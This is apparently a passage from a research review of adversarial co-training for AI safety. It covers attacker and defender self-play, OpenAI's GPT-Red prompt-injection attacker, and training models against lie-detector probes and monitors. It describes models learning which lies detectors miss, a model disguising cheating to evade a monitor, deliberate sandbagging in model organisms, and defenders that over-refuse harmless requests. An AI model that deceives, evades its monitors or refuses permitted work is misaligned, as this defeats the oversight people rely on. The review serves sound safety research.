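The defender that refuses everything, which is useful in the proof, would be no use to its users. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can also be part of an equilibrium. Suppose the attacker sends only requests to which no helpful answer would earn more than 0. The defender then can't do better than refusing, which earns 0. The attacker can't do better either, because a defender that always refuses gets 0 whatever the attacker sends.

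An ideal defender, which refuses only harmful requests and answers all others well, can also be at equilibrium with an attacker that sends only harmful ones. The defender's reward is 0 in both cases, so developers can't tell which kind of defender they have just because training has reached an equilibrium.

This objection applies more to the theorem than to the training that Liu and colleagues ran. A quarter of their training requests were harmless ones that the attacker never rewrote. On each of these, a defender gets a + b for answering safely and a − b for refusing, so one that refuses everything scores 2b less than one that answers safely. The attacker can't remove these requests from the game.

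Training can still push a model towards refusing too much. When Liu and colleagues applied a rival robustness method to Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmless requests the model answered on one benchmark fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker and defender normally reason in private before they write. A version without this reasoning answered 52.8% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 93.6% for the full method.

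### Results on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters and tested them on nine benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, two for answering harmless ones and one for following instructions. Four of the models improved on all nine refusal benchmarks, and the fifth improved on eight. On the benchmark with the most failures, the success rate of attacks on the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 74.2% to 37.2% after training.

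Training on a fixed set of attacks was less effective. Defenders trained this way soon resisted nearly all the attacks in the set but did worse on new ones. In the comparable run with Qwen2.5-14B, attacks from the same difficult benchmark still succeeded 50.5% of the time.

The attacker also used more varied tactics when the defender kept learning. An attacker trained against a fixed defender relied on a single tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, presumably because a tactic that works on an unchanging defender keeps working. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and the attacks were 17.8% more diverse in meaning.

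A defender might learn to score well on WildGuard without becoming safer. To check for this, Liu and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B with a different classifier as referee and used WildGuard only for testing. This copy beat the WildGuard-trained copy on 8 of 11 safety measures, so the gains probably didn't come from exploiting WildGuard's weaknesses.

The researchers also tested the Qwen models against three automated attackers that adapt to their target and were not used in training. Two send a single message, and their success rates fell by between 13% and 51%. The third spreads its attack over a conversation and still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time, compared with 76% to 88% before training. Self-RedTeam's attacker sends only one message per game, so the defenders had never trained against attacks that develop over several turns.

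La Malfa and colleagues measured a smaller benefit when they tested Self-RedTeam themselves. On the same difficult benchmark, the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-14B fell from 84.5% to 66.1%. The two teams evidently used different test settings, because their scores for the untrained model also differed.

### Shared and separate parameters

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that a model makes a poor opponent for itself. If r is the defender's reward and π(·) is the probability that the model assigns to a text, training moves the shared parameters in the direction

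E[r(∇ log π(answer | attack) − ∇ log π(attack))].

The first term trains the defender, and the second trains the attacker. When the defender resists an attack, r is positive, so the update makes the safe answer more likely and the attack less likely. When the attack succeeds, r is negative, so the update makes the unsafe answer less likely and the attack more likely.

When one model plays both attacker and defender, an update meant for one role also changes the other. Two separate models would get the same training signals, but each would apply only its own. La Malfa and colleagues show that, in a shared model, a small defender step of size η changes the attacker's expected reward by about η times the inner product of the two roles' gradients. When the gradients conflict, this product is negative, so improving the defender weakens the attacker. They expect such a model to settle into what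 they call *self-consistency*, in which the attacker mostly produces attacks that the defender can already handle.

This argument shows that the roles can interfere with each other, but not how strongly. If a model uses mostly different features for attacking and defending, the inner product could be close to zero.

To fix this, La Malfa and colleagues freeze the shared model and give each role its own *adapter*, a set of additional parameters that adds about 1% to 3% to the model's size. Updating the defender then no longer changes the attacker's parameters, although the two still affect each other through the games they play. The table shows the results on one benchmark of disguised harmful requests.

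| Model | Attack success before training | After training with shared parameters | After training with separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2% | 23.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.9% | 17.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.6% | 11.6% | 13.1% |

Separate adapters helped the smallest model most and gave no advantage on this benchmark at 14 billion parameters. Larger models may have more capacity to keep the two roles apart. Training with adapters was also sometimes unstable, and some runs ended with the model producing nonsense.

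The researchers then ran a cross-play test on 100 harmful requests. Each method's attacker faced the other method's defender and an untrained Qwen model, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each attack succeeded.

| Attacker | Success against the untrained model | Success against the other method's defender |
|---|---|---|
| Shared parameters, 3B | 18% | 6% |
| Separate adapters, 3B | 35% | 17% |
| Shared parameters, 7B | 9% | 6% |
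| Separate adapters, 7B | 24% | 18% |

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the shared-parameter defender is much more permissive. But that defender faced the stronger attacker, so a fairer measure is how much each defender reduced its attacker's success compared with the untrained model. At 3 billion parameters, the adapter-trained defender reduced it by two thirds and the shared-parameter defender by about half. At 7 billion, the reductions were a third and a quarter. With only 100 requests per pairing, these differences are too small to show which defender is better. The evidence that separation produces stronger attackers is more convincing, because both attackers faced the same untrained model.

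*MAGIC* (Wen et al., 2026) separates the roles more completely by training the attacker and defender as two distinct models. *AdvGame*, from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2025), also uses two models, but its game isn't zero-sum, and its judge compares pairs of answers instead of scoring each one alone.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third role, an evaluator that learns alongside the attacker and defender. Unlike a fixed classifier, an evaluator that learns could correct its own blind spots, but it would need reliable labels, as the verifiers in prover-verifier games do.

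Results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that having an adaptive attacker matters more than whether the attacker and defender are separate models. The table compares training separate models, training a single model for both roles, and training only the defender. It shows how often disguised harmful requests succeeded and how often the model answered harmless requests that looked suspicious.

| Training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
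|---|---|---|
| None, as measured in *MAGIC* | 65.9% | 99.2% |
| Defender only, in *MAGIC* | 2.8% | 68.0% |
| Two separate models, in *MAGIC* | 28.1% | 95.6% |
| None, as measured by Liu and colleagues | 67.5% | 98.4% |
| One shared model, by Liu and colleagues | 21.4% | 93.6% |

The defender that trained alone was by far the hardest to attack, but it refused almost a third of the harmless requests. Co-trained defenders were somewhat less resistant but much more useful, and the balance was similar whether co-training used one model or two. The comparison is rough because the two teams ran their own tests, but their untrained models had similar scores. A defender's robustness score is therefore of little use without the share of harmless requests it answers.

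### An attacker trained against many defenders

OpenAI has used this approach on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker that specializes in *prompt injections*, texts that try to make an AI system follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. An injection can be direct, arriving in the conversation, or indirect, hidden in material the system reads while it works, such as a web page or an email. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training took about as much computation as OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs for its products.

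GPT-Red learned by attacking a varied population of defenders that trained at the same time. It earned a reward only if its attack succeeded and obeyed rules about what a realistic attacker could change. For prompt injections, the defenders had to ignore the attack and complete their original task, so they could not succeed by refusing to do anything.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a few similar attacks. When the researchers instead trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, it learned to search for each one's weakness, and attacks that worked on one defender often failed on the others.

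During a smaller self-play run, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender caught up, then rose again. This could have been a sign of cycling, so Wallace and colleagues ran a time-shift test with saved versions of both sides. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, which points to escalation on the attacker's side. The defender also became more resistant, fairly steadily, to attacks outside its training. Attackers trained against a fixed defender, by contrast, improved mainly against that defender.

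OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public red-teaming contest, which differed from those in its training. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. It also achieved all three of its goals against a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practicing on a simulated version.

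Co-training accounts for only part of GPT-Red's lead over human testers. GPT-5.5 without this training did about as well as the testers when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could first try its attacks on the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. That rate is per attempt, so if attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 1,400 tries.

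In harder tests, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's indirect attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some groups of tasks out of training, including all coding-agent tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these tests, though errors in the test labels account for some of the failures. In the contest scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's new attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded, and GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks from the contest.

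OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6's general abilities were unaffected and that its robustness gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

GPT-Red had finished training before it generated these attacks, so it wasn't co-trained with GPT-5.6. During testing, GPT-Red could still try different attacks on GPT-5.6, but its parameters no longer changed in response to GPT-5.6's defenses. The low failure rate therefore shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist this attacker. OpenAI would have to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 to find out how well it resists an adaptive one, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their verifiers.

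Across several releases, OpenAI's process resembles co-training in which attacker and defender take turns. Over the preceding six months, the company had trained progressively stronger attackers and used them to train successive models. It expects each more robust model to provide a better training signal for the next attacker. But the figures it published in July 2026 end with GPT-5.6, so they don't show whether later models are equally robust.

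Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that in September OpenAI disclosed another class of failure that GPT-Red had found. The failure had appeared only in simulations, and OpenAI plans to train future models against it.

### Whether training comes to cover all attacks

Supporters of co-evolution expect it to cover more and more of the possible attacks. A defender that keeps learning makes old attacks less effective, which gives the attacker a reason to look for new ones. The greater variety of Self-RedTeam's attacks supports this. An early version of GPT-Red also discovered a class of attack that outside researchers found independently at about the same time, so the search can find attacks that humans also find. If training reached the equilibrium in Liu and colleagues' theorem, no attack would work.

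The opposing view is that a defender learns to resist only the attacks its attacker explores. Suppose there are 20 equally common kinds of attack, but the attacker can produce only 15 of them. Co-training could reduce this attacker's success rate to zero. But if nothing the defender learned carried over to the other five kinds, an outsider who chose among all 20 would still succeed a quarter of the time.

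The attacker's search is limited in practice. The attacker starts from an existing language model, and in Self-RedTeam a KL penalty keeps it close to that model. The game's rules also exclude some attacks, such as multi-turn attacks in Self-RedTeam. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red has had less training on image-based attacks, multi-turn attacks and attempts to obtain forbidden content.

The referee's errors also limit which attacks are found. If an attack succeeds but the referee labels the defender's answer safe, the attacker gets no reward, so training does not reinforce the attack. The defender is also rewarded for its unsafe answer. Co-training can therefore leave an attack undiscovered, or make the defender more vulnerable to it, while the measured attack success rate keeps falling.

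The evidence supports a position between these two views. GPT-5.6 resisted most attacks in groups of tasks it had never trained on, so some of what it learned carried over. But its failure rate on those tasks was far higher than on GPT-Red's direct injections, and Self-RedTeam's defenders gained least against attacks that unfold over several turns. Part of the gap for GPT-5.6 exists because the researchers deliberately saved the strongest attacks for the tests.

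A low success rate for the training attacker could mean that the defender is robust in general or only that it resists that attacker. To find out which, developers need to test the defender against attackers from outside the training run. These should differ from the training attacker in more than their random starting point, because two attackers that begin as copies of the same language model and are scored by the same referee are likely to miss many of the same attacks.

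## Training a model against a detector of its lies

Developers can train a model against a lie detector by giving the model less reward for answers that the detector flags. In most such experiments, the detector stays fixed while the model adapts, so they cover only the deceiver's side of co-evolution. The detectors in this section are probes, which read the model's activations. Developers can also train against a monitor of the model's written reasoning, which carries similar risks.

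### Labels from a lie detector

Developers often train models on *preferences*. A labeler compares two answers to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer that labelers choose. If labelers miss skillful lies, this method rewards lying.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether a lie detector can solve this problem. They assumed that ordinary labelers prefer a lie to the truth unless someone exposes the lie, and that expensive experts can recognize lies. The detector picks out suspicious answers for the experts to review.

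The researchers built a set of 65,000 examples. Each contains background information for an AI assistant, a question from a user, and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. The background is the ground truth, and the deceptive answer contradicts it. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

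The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers trained a probe on 5% of the examples, using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it read each answer.
2. They applied the probe to most of the remaining examples. An undetected lie received a reward of +2, the truth +1 and a detected lie −1. A formula that stood in for the labelers then chose the preferred answer in each pair.
3. They trained the language model on these preferences.
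4. GPT-4o judged how many of the trained model's answers to new questions were deceptive.

If R_t is the reward for the truthful answer and R_d the reward for the deceptive one, the formula prefers the truthful answer with probability

e^(R_t)/(e^(R_t) + e^(R_d)).

An undetected lie is therefore preferred to the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie is preferred to the truth about 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for detected lies, but its formula and rewards yield about 12%.) The detector played no further part in training, so the model could learn about the detector's weaknesses only through these preferences.

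### Learning from its own attempts or from fixed examples

Cundy and Gleave tested both *on-policy* training, where a model learns from its own attempts, and *off-policy* training, where it learns from fixed examples. For on-policy training, they first trained a *reward model* to predict which answers labelers would prefer. The language model then wrote eight answers to each question, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. For off-policy training, the language model learned to favor the preferred answer in each existing pair.

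On-policy training produced models that lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector's true positive rate was below about 75%. With off-policy training, the deception rate rose gradually as the detector got worse but stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates. The table shows three of the trained models.

| Model | Share of lies the detector caught during labeling | Share of the model's answers that were lies |
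|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 22% |
| On-policy training, accurate detector | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy training, weak detector | 57% | 93% |
| Off-policy training | 82% | 15% |

The original model already lied in 22% of its answers, often when the background said that someone was forcing the assistant to lie. Off-policy training thus barely changed how often the model lied. The advantage of off-policy training is that the model did not learn the deception that the labels rewarded.

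Even the model that lied in 93% of its answers remained distinguishable from an honest one. Nearly all its answers scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of its lies but also raised more false alarms.

### Why average accuracy overstates deterrence

Suppose every lie ran the same risk p of detection. A lie would then earn 2 with probability 1 − p and −1 with probability p, for an average of

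2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p.

If the detector catches a fraction p of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2 − 3p. The truth earns 1, so lying would earn a higher average reward only if p were below one third. A detector that caught 70% of lies would reduce the average reward for a lie to −0.1, so training should strongly favor honesty.

The formula that turns rewards into preferences changes this threshold only slightly. If the detection rate is p, a lie is preferred to the truth in about 0.73 − 0.61p of comparisons, which is more than half only if p is below about 38%. But according to the paper, the on-policy models switched to lying at a much higher detection rate, between about 60% and 75% depending on the reward model.

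This happens because some lies are easier to detect than others. Suppose a detector always catches 70% of the lies in a dataset and never catches the other 30%. A model that picks its lies at random from this dataset gets an average reward of −0.1 per lie, while one that tells only the undetectable kind gets 2. A model that explores can discover which kind gets more reward, because it tries several answers to each question and the reward model gives higher rewards to those that resemble undetected lies. Training therefore changes which lies the model tells, so the true positive rate measured on the dataset may no longer apply.

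A larger penalty for detected lies would not solve this, because a lie that always escapes detection would still earn 2 points. If every lie has the same probability p of being detected, and a detected lie loses L points instead of 1, lying is worthwhile only when p is below 1/(2 + L). Raising L to 4 therefore lowers the threshold from a third to a sixth.

Models trained with detectors that caught over 90% of lies were mostly honest, even though, by this reasoning, lying should still be rewarded with any detector that consistently misses the same kinds of lies. One likely reason is that the reward model had too few examples of undetected lies. In the 58,500 pairs used for preference learning, a detector that catches 70% of lies leaves 17,550 undetected, while one that catches 99% leaves 585.

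Cundy and Gleave tested this idea with a stronger reward model that learned directly from the true rewards. It recognized about 55% of undetected lies when the detector caught 70% of all lies, but only about 35% when the detector caught 88%. They doubt this explains everything, because the deception rate jumped from about 25% to about 90% between those two points. Still, such a jump is plausible if on-policy training pushes the model towards whichever answer scores higher, even by a small margin.

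The models' honesty therefore seems to depend partly on what the reward model failed to learn. The models switched to lying at a true positive rate of about 75% with the stronger reward model, compared with about 60% with the ordinary one. More capable reward models could make a given detector less safe to train with.

Random checks by experts don't have this weakness, because every lie is equally likely to be checked, whatever its wording. If experts never err, checking slightly more than a third of all answers would deter lying, just as a committed checking rate does in the inspection game. But that would take over 40,000 expert labels for 120,000 answers.

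A detector can help experts catch far more lies with the same effort. Cundy and Gleave consider a case where 10% of answers are lies and a rough detector catches 80% of them. Training this detector and reviewing everything it flags would take about 18,000 expert labels. With the same effort, experts checking answers at random would cover only 15% of them, and a lie would still receive an average reward of about 1.5. The detector's advantage disappears if the model learns which lies the detector misses.

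### The KL penalty and the researchers' advice

The KL penalty limits how far a model can follow these incentives. On-policy training maximizes R − βD, where R is the reward, D measures how far the model's answers have moved from the reference model's, and β is the strength of the penalty. The reference model was a version of Llama fine-tuned on the preferred answers, and it lied relatively rarely.

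When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a stronger penalty (higher β) brought deception down towards zero, but with β below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, β made much less difference. β also had little effect on off-policy training, which kept deception below 10% at every setting with this more accurate detector.

In this experiment, the KL penalty preserved the model's honesty, though developers usually think of it as a way to keep a model's writing fluent. It preserved honesty only because the reference model was fairly honest. A strong penalty towards a deceptive reference model would preserve deception.

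Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies in the relevant kind of data. They also advise off-policy training, a strong KL penalty towards a trusted and honest model, and a held-out monitor to check for evasion.

Most of this advice has drawbacks. Cundy and Gleave's probe caught about 91% of lies with a false positive rate of 1%, but catching more than 99% required a false positive rate above 10%. Off-policy training usually produces weaker models than on-policy training. Developers of reasoning models tend to use weak KL penalties, so Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether a strong one is practical for the most advanced models.

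### Larger models and direct penalties

Larger models could make this method safer, because Cundy and Gleave's probes became more accurate with model size. They could also make it riskier, because larger reward models should need fewer examples to learn a detector's weaknesses. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found that the gain in probe accuracy had the stronger effect in their experiments. They trained Llama 3 models on-policy and adjusted the KL penalty so that every model moved about the same distance from its reference model.

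With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the labeled data, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the 1-billion-parameter model and 14% from the 405-billion-parameter model. The trend is encouraging, but 14% is still high for such an accurate detector. GPT-4o again judged which answers were lies, and it agreed with people on only 91% of answers in the earlier study, so some of the 14% may be its mistakes.

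Differences between the data used to train the detector and the data used to train the model could raise the false positive rate to impractical levels. Detectors therefore need training examples that resemble the model's actual task, where developers may have the least ground truth.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a version without expert review, in which every flagged answer received a negative reward. It did about as well as the original method with highly accurate detectors, but results varied widely with weaker ones. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary test of the same idea, deception rose again when the detector's true positive rate exceeded 90%. At that level the detector also flagged many truthful answers, so training penalized some of them and may have revealed more to the model about what the detector flags.

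In both studies, the detector influenced only the labels. Developers can instead subtract a probe's score from the reward, as Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues did in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), a study of where honesty emerges in reinforcement learning with deception probes. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, such training can also produce evasion, but a strong enough KL penalty or a heavy enough probe penalty prevents it. The KL result agrees with Cundy and Gleave's. A heavier probe penalty can help only if the probe scores most lies above zero, because it can't deter a lie that incurs no penalty.

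### Detectors that fail without an opponent

A probe can also lose accuracy even when nothing in training rewards evasion, because it is fitted to the activations of one version of a model and further training changes them. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured this effect in 2,520 tests. Duan trained probes for four safety-related properties on two language models, then froze the probes and applied them to updated versions of the same models.

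Duan measured accuracy by *AUC*, the probability that a probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Storing a model's parameters less precisely to save memory rarely harmed the probes. After ordinary fine-tuning, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. In about 14% of tests, AUC ended below 0.7, which Duan counts as unusable.

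The table gives the results for each kind of probe, averaged over all updates by taking the median.

| What the probe detects | Change in AUC | Change in true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | Tests with a large drop in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | −0.089 | −7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −10 points | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | −0.014 | −12 points | 21% |
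| Requests a model should refuse | −0.005 | −3 points | 8% |

A small drop in AUC can conceal a large drop in detection at the strict thresholds that matter most. The typical probe for harmful requests lost 0.024 in AUC, but its detection rate at a strict threshold fell by 10 percentage points. If a lie detector's detection rate fell by the same amount, from 80% to 70%, it would enter the range where Cundy and Gleave's on-policy models switched to lying. Their detector avoided this problem because it labeled the data before preference training began and always read the original model.

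*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports faster decay, with probes matched to a model falling to nearly chance within 1,500 further training steps in all six pairings tested. Correcting for a rotation of the activations recovered about half of what the probes had lost, and a more general linear correction recovered the rest.

Not every update has this effect. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, one trained on a stronger model's reasoning and the other trained to follow instructions. The direction that separated safe from unsafe requests rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC on the main test set changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

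A probe can tolerate such a rotation because it measures activations along only one direction. If the separation between two classes rotates by an angle θ, the probe's original direction still captures cos θ of it, or 87% for a 30° rotation. Tsatsos found that the probes kept more of the separation than this formula predicts.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos tested mainly on XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous and dangerous ones that resemble them. Duan used the same collection for his most stable probe. Some distinctions may survive training better than others. Neither study tested lie detectors, so researchers would have to measure how well those survive training.

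A probe can also lose accuracy because training changes the model, even if the model hasn't learned to evade it. To tell whether training against the probe caused the loss, developers need a comparison run with similar training in which the probe has no influence.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, ran such a comparison with a small model that often wrote toxic replies. They used off-policy preference training and chose the preferred replies either with probes or with a classifier that read only the text. They then tested two kinds of probe not used in training, held-out probes from the original model and new probes from the trained one.

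| Source of the preferences | Toxic replies after training | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. Training against probes reduced toxicity slightly less than training with the classifier, but it left toxicity easier to detect. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training the model to prefer replies with low probe scores creates an incentive to preserve the features that probes use. They ran each condition only once and describe the results as noisy. When they instead penalized the probe's score directly during fine-tuning, training against probes showed no such advantage.

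### Detectors that change with the model

If fine-tuning mostly moves information around inside a model, developers can restore a probe by refitting it. Duan found that a simple realignment of the activations repaired all 111 failed probes he tried it on, without new labels. A few forms of training do more lasting damage. One objective in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* removed the information itself, so newly trained probes failed too.

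*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) is the most direct test of refitting a probe during training. At each step, the model wrote answers to a set of prompts, a probe scored their activations, and training pushed the scores towards the harmless or honest side. A KL penalty limited other changes to the model. The researchers kept the probe frozen in some runs and, in others, refitted it to the model's current activations after every step, either by continuing to train the existing probe or by training a new one.

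They first tried this on harmfulness, using two models that readily complied with dangerous requests. The table shows how harmful the models' answers were on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Probe used in training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B, with refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Updated after each step | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Replaced after each step | 0.09 | 0.10 |

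Models trained against a frozen probe soon satisfied it completely but continued to give harmful answers. Refitting the probe reduced those answers, whether or not the new probe started from the old one. The exact scores are less certain, because a second measurement in the paper gives 0.35 instead of 0.22 for Llama with an updated probe.

The models' answers became less harmful but not always better. The models almost never refused openly. They often treated a dangerous request as if it were about something innocent, and many answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text. Training against a probe penalizes bad answers without showing the model what to write instead.

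The results for honesty were cleaner. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against updated probes for dishonesty and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with a single linear probe and to 70–75% with sets of 16 probes. The answers stayed coherent, and the model's general abilities barely changed.

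These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the version of the model with the best MASK score from each run. Even the best version was dishonest on a quarter of the prompts. The comparison between frozen and updated probes comes from the harmfulness runs, so it is only indirect evidence that refitting the probes made the model more honest.

New linear probes detected dishonesty about as well in the trained models as in the original. On examples like those used to train the probes, their AUC was 0.98 to 0.99 for the trained models and 0.99 for the original. On MASK, it was 0.69 to 0.72 for the trained models and 0.73 for the original, so the probes were much weaker there even on the original model. In the models that had satisfied a frozen probe, that probe had become useless, but new probes could still detect harmfulness.

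Refitting the probe brings this experiment closer to co-evolution, but the probe adapts only to changes in how the model's activations represent known cases of dishonesty. The researchers fitted each new probe to the same labeled examples as the first, without adding new lies that the model had begun to tell, so a refitted probe could still miss a new kind of lie. By contrast, Kirchner and colleagues gave each new verifier labeled examples of the errors that had fooled the previous one.

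Time-shift tests are also harder to interpret when the detector is a probe. In the harmfulness runs, the updated probes rotated by up to about 90° from their starting direction. A late probe might fail on an early model because it no longer detects old lies, or only because the early model's activations are arranged differently. Developers would have to realign the activations before they could tell escalation from cycling.

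### Reading answers with a frozen model

Developers can avoid refitting a probe by attaching it to a frozen copy of the original model. The copy reads the answers of the model in training, so changes in the trained model's activations can't affect the reward. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B. When one set of probes flagged a claim as probably false, the model could keep, correct or retract it. Other probes, attached to the frozen copy, rewarded good corrections and retractions.

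The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. The rest came from the corrections and their effect on what the model wrote next. When the model wrote without corrections, it made almost as many factual claims as before, so it had not simply become more cautious.

Prasad and colleagues thought the reward probes might work less well on the trained model's own activations, but the probes selected good corrections just as successfully there. They conclude that learning the intended behavior was easier than evading the probes, though they caution that longer training might change this. Hallucinations also differ from lies, because a model can't conceal that a claim is false if it has no information that the claim is false.

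A detector that runs on a frozen copy of the model can pick up only what is in the text, while a probe on the model being trained might also pick up knowledge or intentions that the model leaves out of its answer. Using a frozen copy protects the detector from drift but loses some of the evidence that made probes attractive as lie detectors.

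## Choices in training a monitor alongside a model

One way to keep a model's training from disturbing a detector is to run the detector on a frozen copy of the model. Developers also have to choose which side learns and whether the monitor's verdicts affect the model's reward. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor learns from a fixed model | The model can't adapt to the monitor | The monitor may fail once the model changes, as some of Duan's probes did |
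| The model trains against a fixed monitor | It is simple, and can reduce lying if the monitor misses little | The model can learn which lies the monitor misses, as Cundy and Gleave's did |
| Both adapt in turn | The monitor can learn from lies that fooled it, as Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers did | Every round needs ground truth about new lies, and the two sides may cycle |
| The monitor keeps learning, but its verdicts never reach the model's reward | The model has no direct incentive to evade the monitor | The monitor does nothing by itself to make the model honest |

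Developers can combine these arrangements, for example by letting one monitor adapt in turn with the model while keeping another away from the reward.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that repeated feedback from a monitor can make a model much better at evading it. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes asking the model to disguise examples of cheating that a training monitor reliably caught. After one attempt, the monitor still flagged every example often enough to count as a severe issue. After up to 50 attempts, with the model able to see the monitor's reasoning between them, about 40% of the examples fell below that level. Anthropic considers the repeated version unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train models against this monitor. A developer who did train against its monitor would also give the model many attempts, but with only a score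 as feedback.

The drawback of withholding the monitor's verdicts from training is that the developer knows about deception but doesn't use that knowledge to train it away. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* weighs the benefit of such training against the risk of selecting for subtler deception. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 100 candidate models would deceive, and a monitor catches 18 of them. Discarding those 18 leaves 2 undetected deceivers. If training against the monitor instead makes 15 of the 20 honest and teaches the other 5 to evade it, fewer models deceive, but 5 go undetected instead of 2. Training is still the better choice if a held-out monitor can catch at least 4 of those 5, or if discarding 18 models is impractical.

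### What counts as a lie

A monitor can learn from its mistakes only if someone can tell which cases were lies. EleutherAI, a research group, discusses this problem in its retrospective on Aletheia's Quest, a July 2026 contest in which 19 teams built lie detectors. The organizers established what a model believed by asking it several times without any pressure to lie, then counted a later statement as a lie if it contradicted that belief.

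The benchmark's definition of lying ignores whether anyone is misled. Under it, a model lies if it announces that its answer will be deceptive and then says Ankara is in Luxembourg. The definition doesn't cover a report on a long task that misleads by omission but contains no false claims. The functional definition from research on animal signals excludes the first case and covers the second. Developers have to choose a definition before they collect labels, because a monitor trained on false statements may never learn to notice omissions.

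Even with an agreed definition, the labels may be wrong. Researchers often test detectors on *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to misbehave. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it or may repeat it by reflex. The paper surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. One had supposedly learned that its user was a woman, but in tests where the user's gender mattered, it still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

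Labeling sincere mistakes as lies can distort both testing and training. Suppose that 20 of 100 statements labeled as lies are sincere mistakes. A monitor that flagged every real lie and nothing else would appear to catch only 80% of the lies. A monitor trained on the same labels would learn to treat sincere mistakes as lies.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms that state a hidden belief in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. They checked some of these beliefs on unfamiliar tasks. For example, models trained to underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new mathematics questions. But confirming a hidden belief is a form of lie detection, so a test set built this way can include only lies that some method can already detect.

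### How good detectors are now

Cooney and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table compares models told to lie with the new model organisms, which learned to lie through training.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
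| Probe that reads the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier that uses replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

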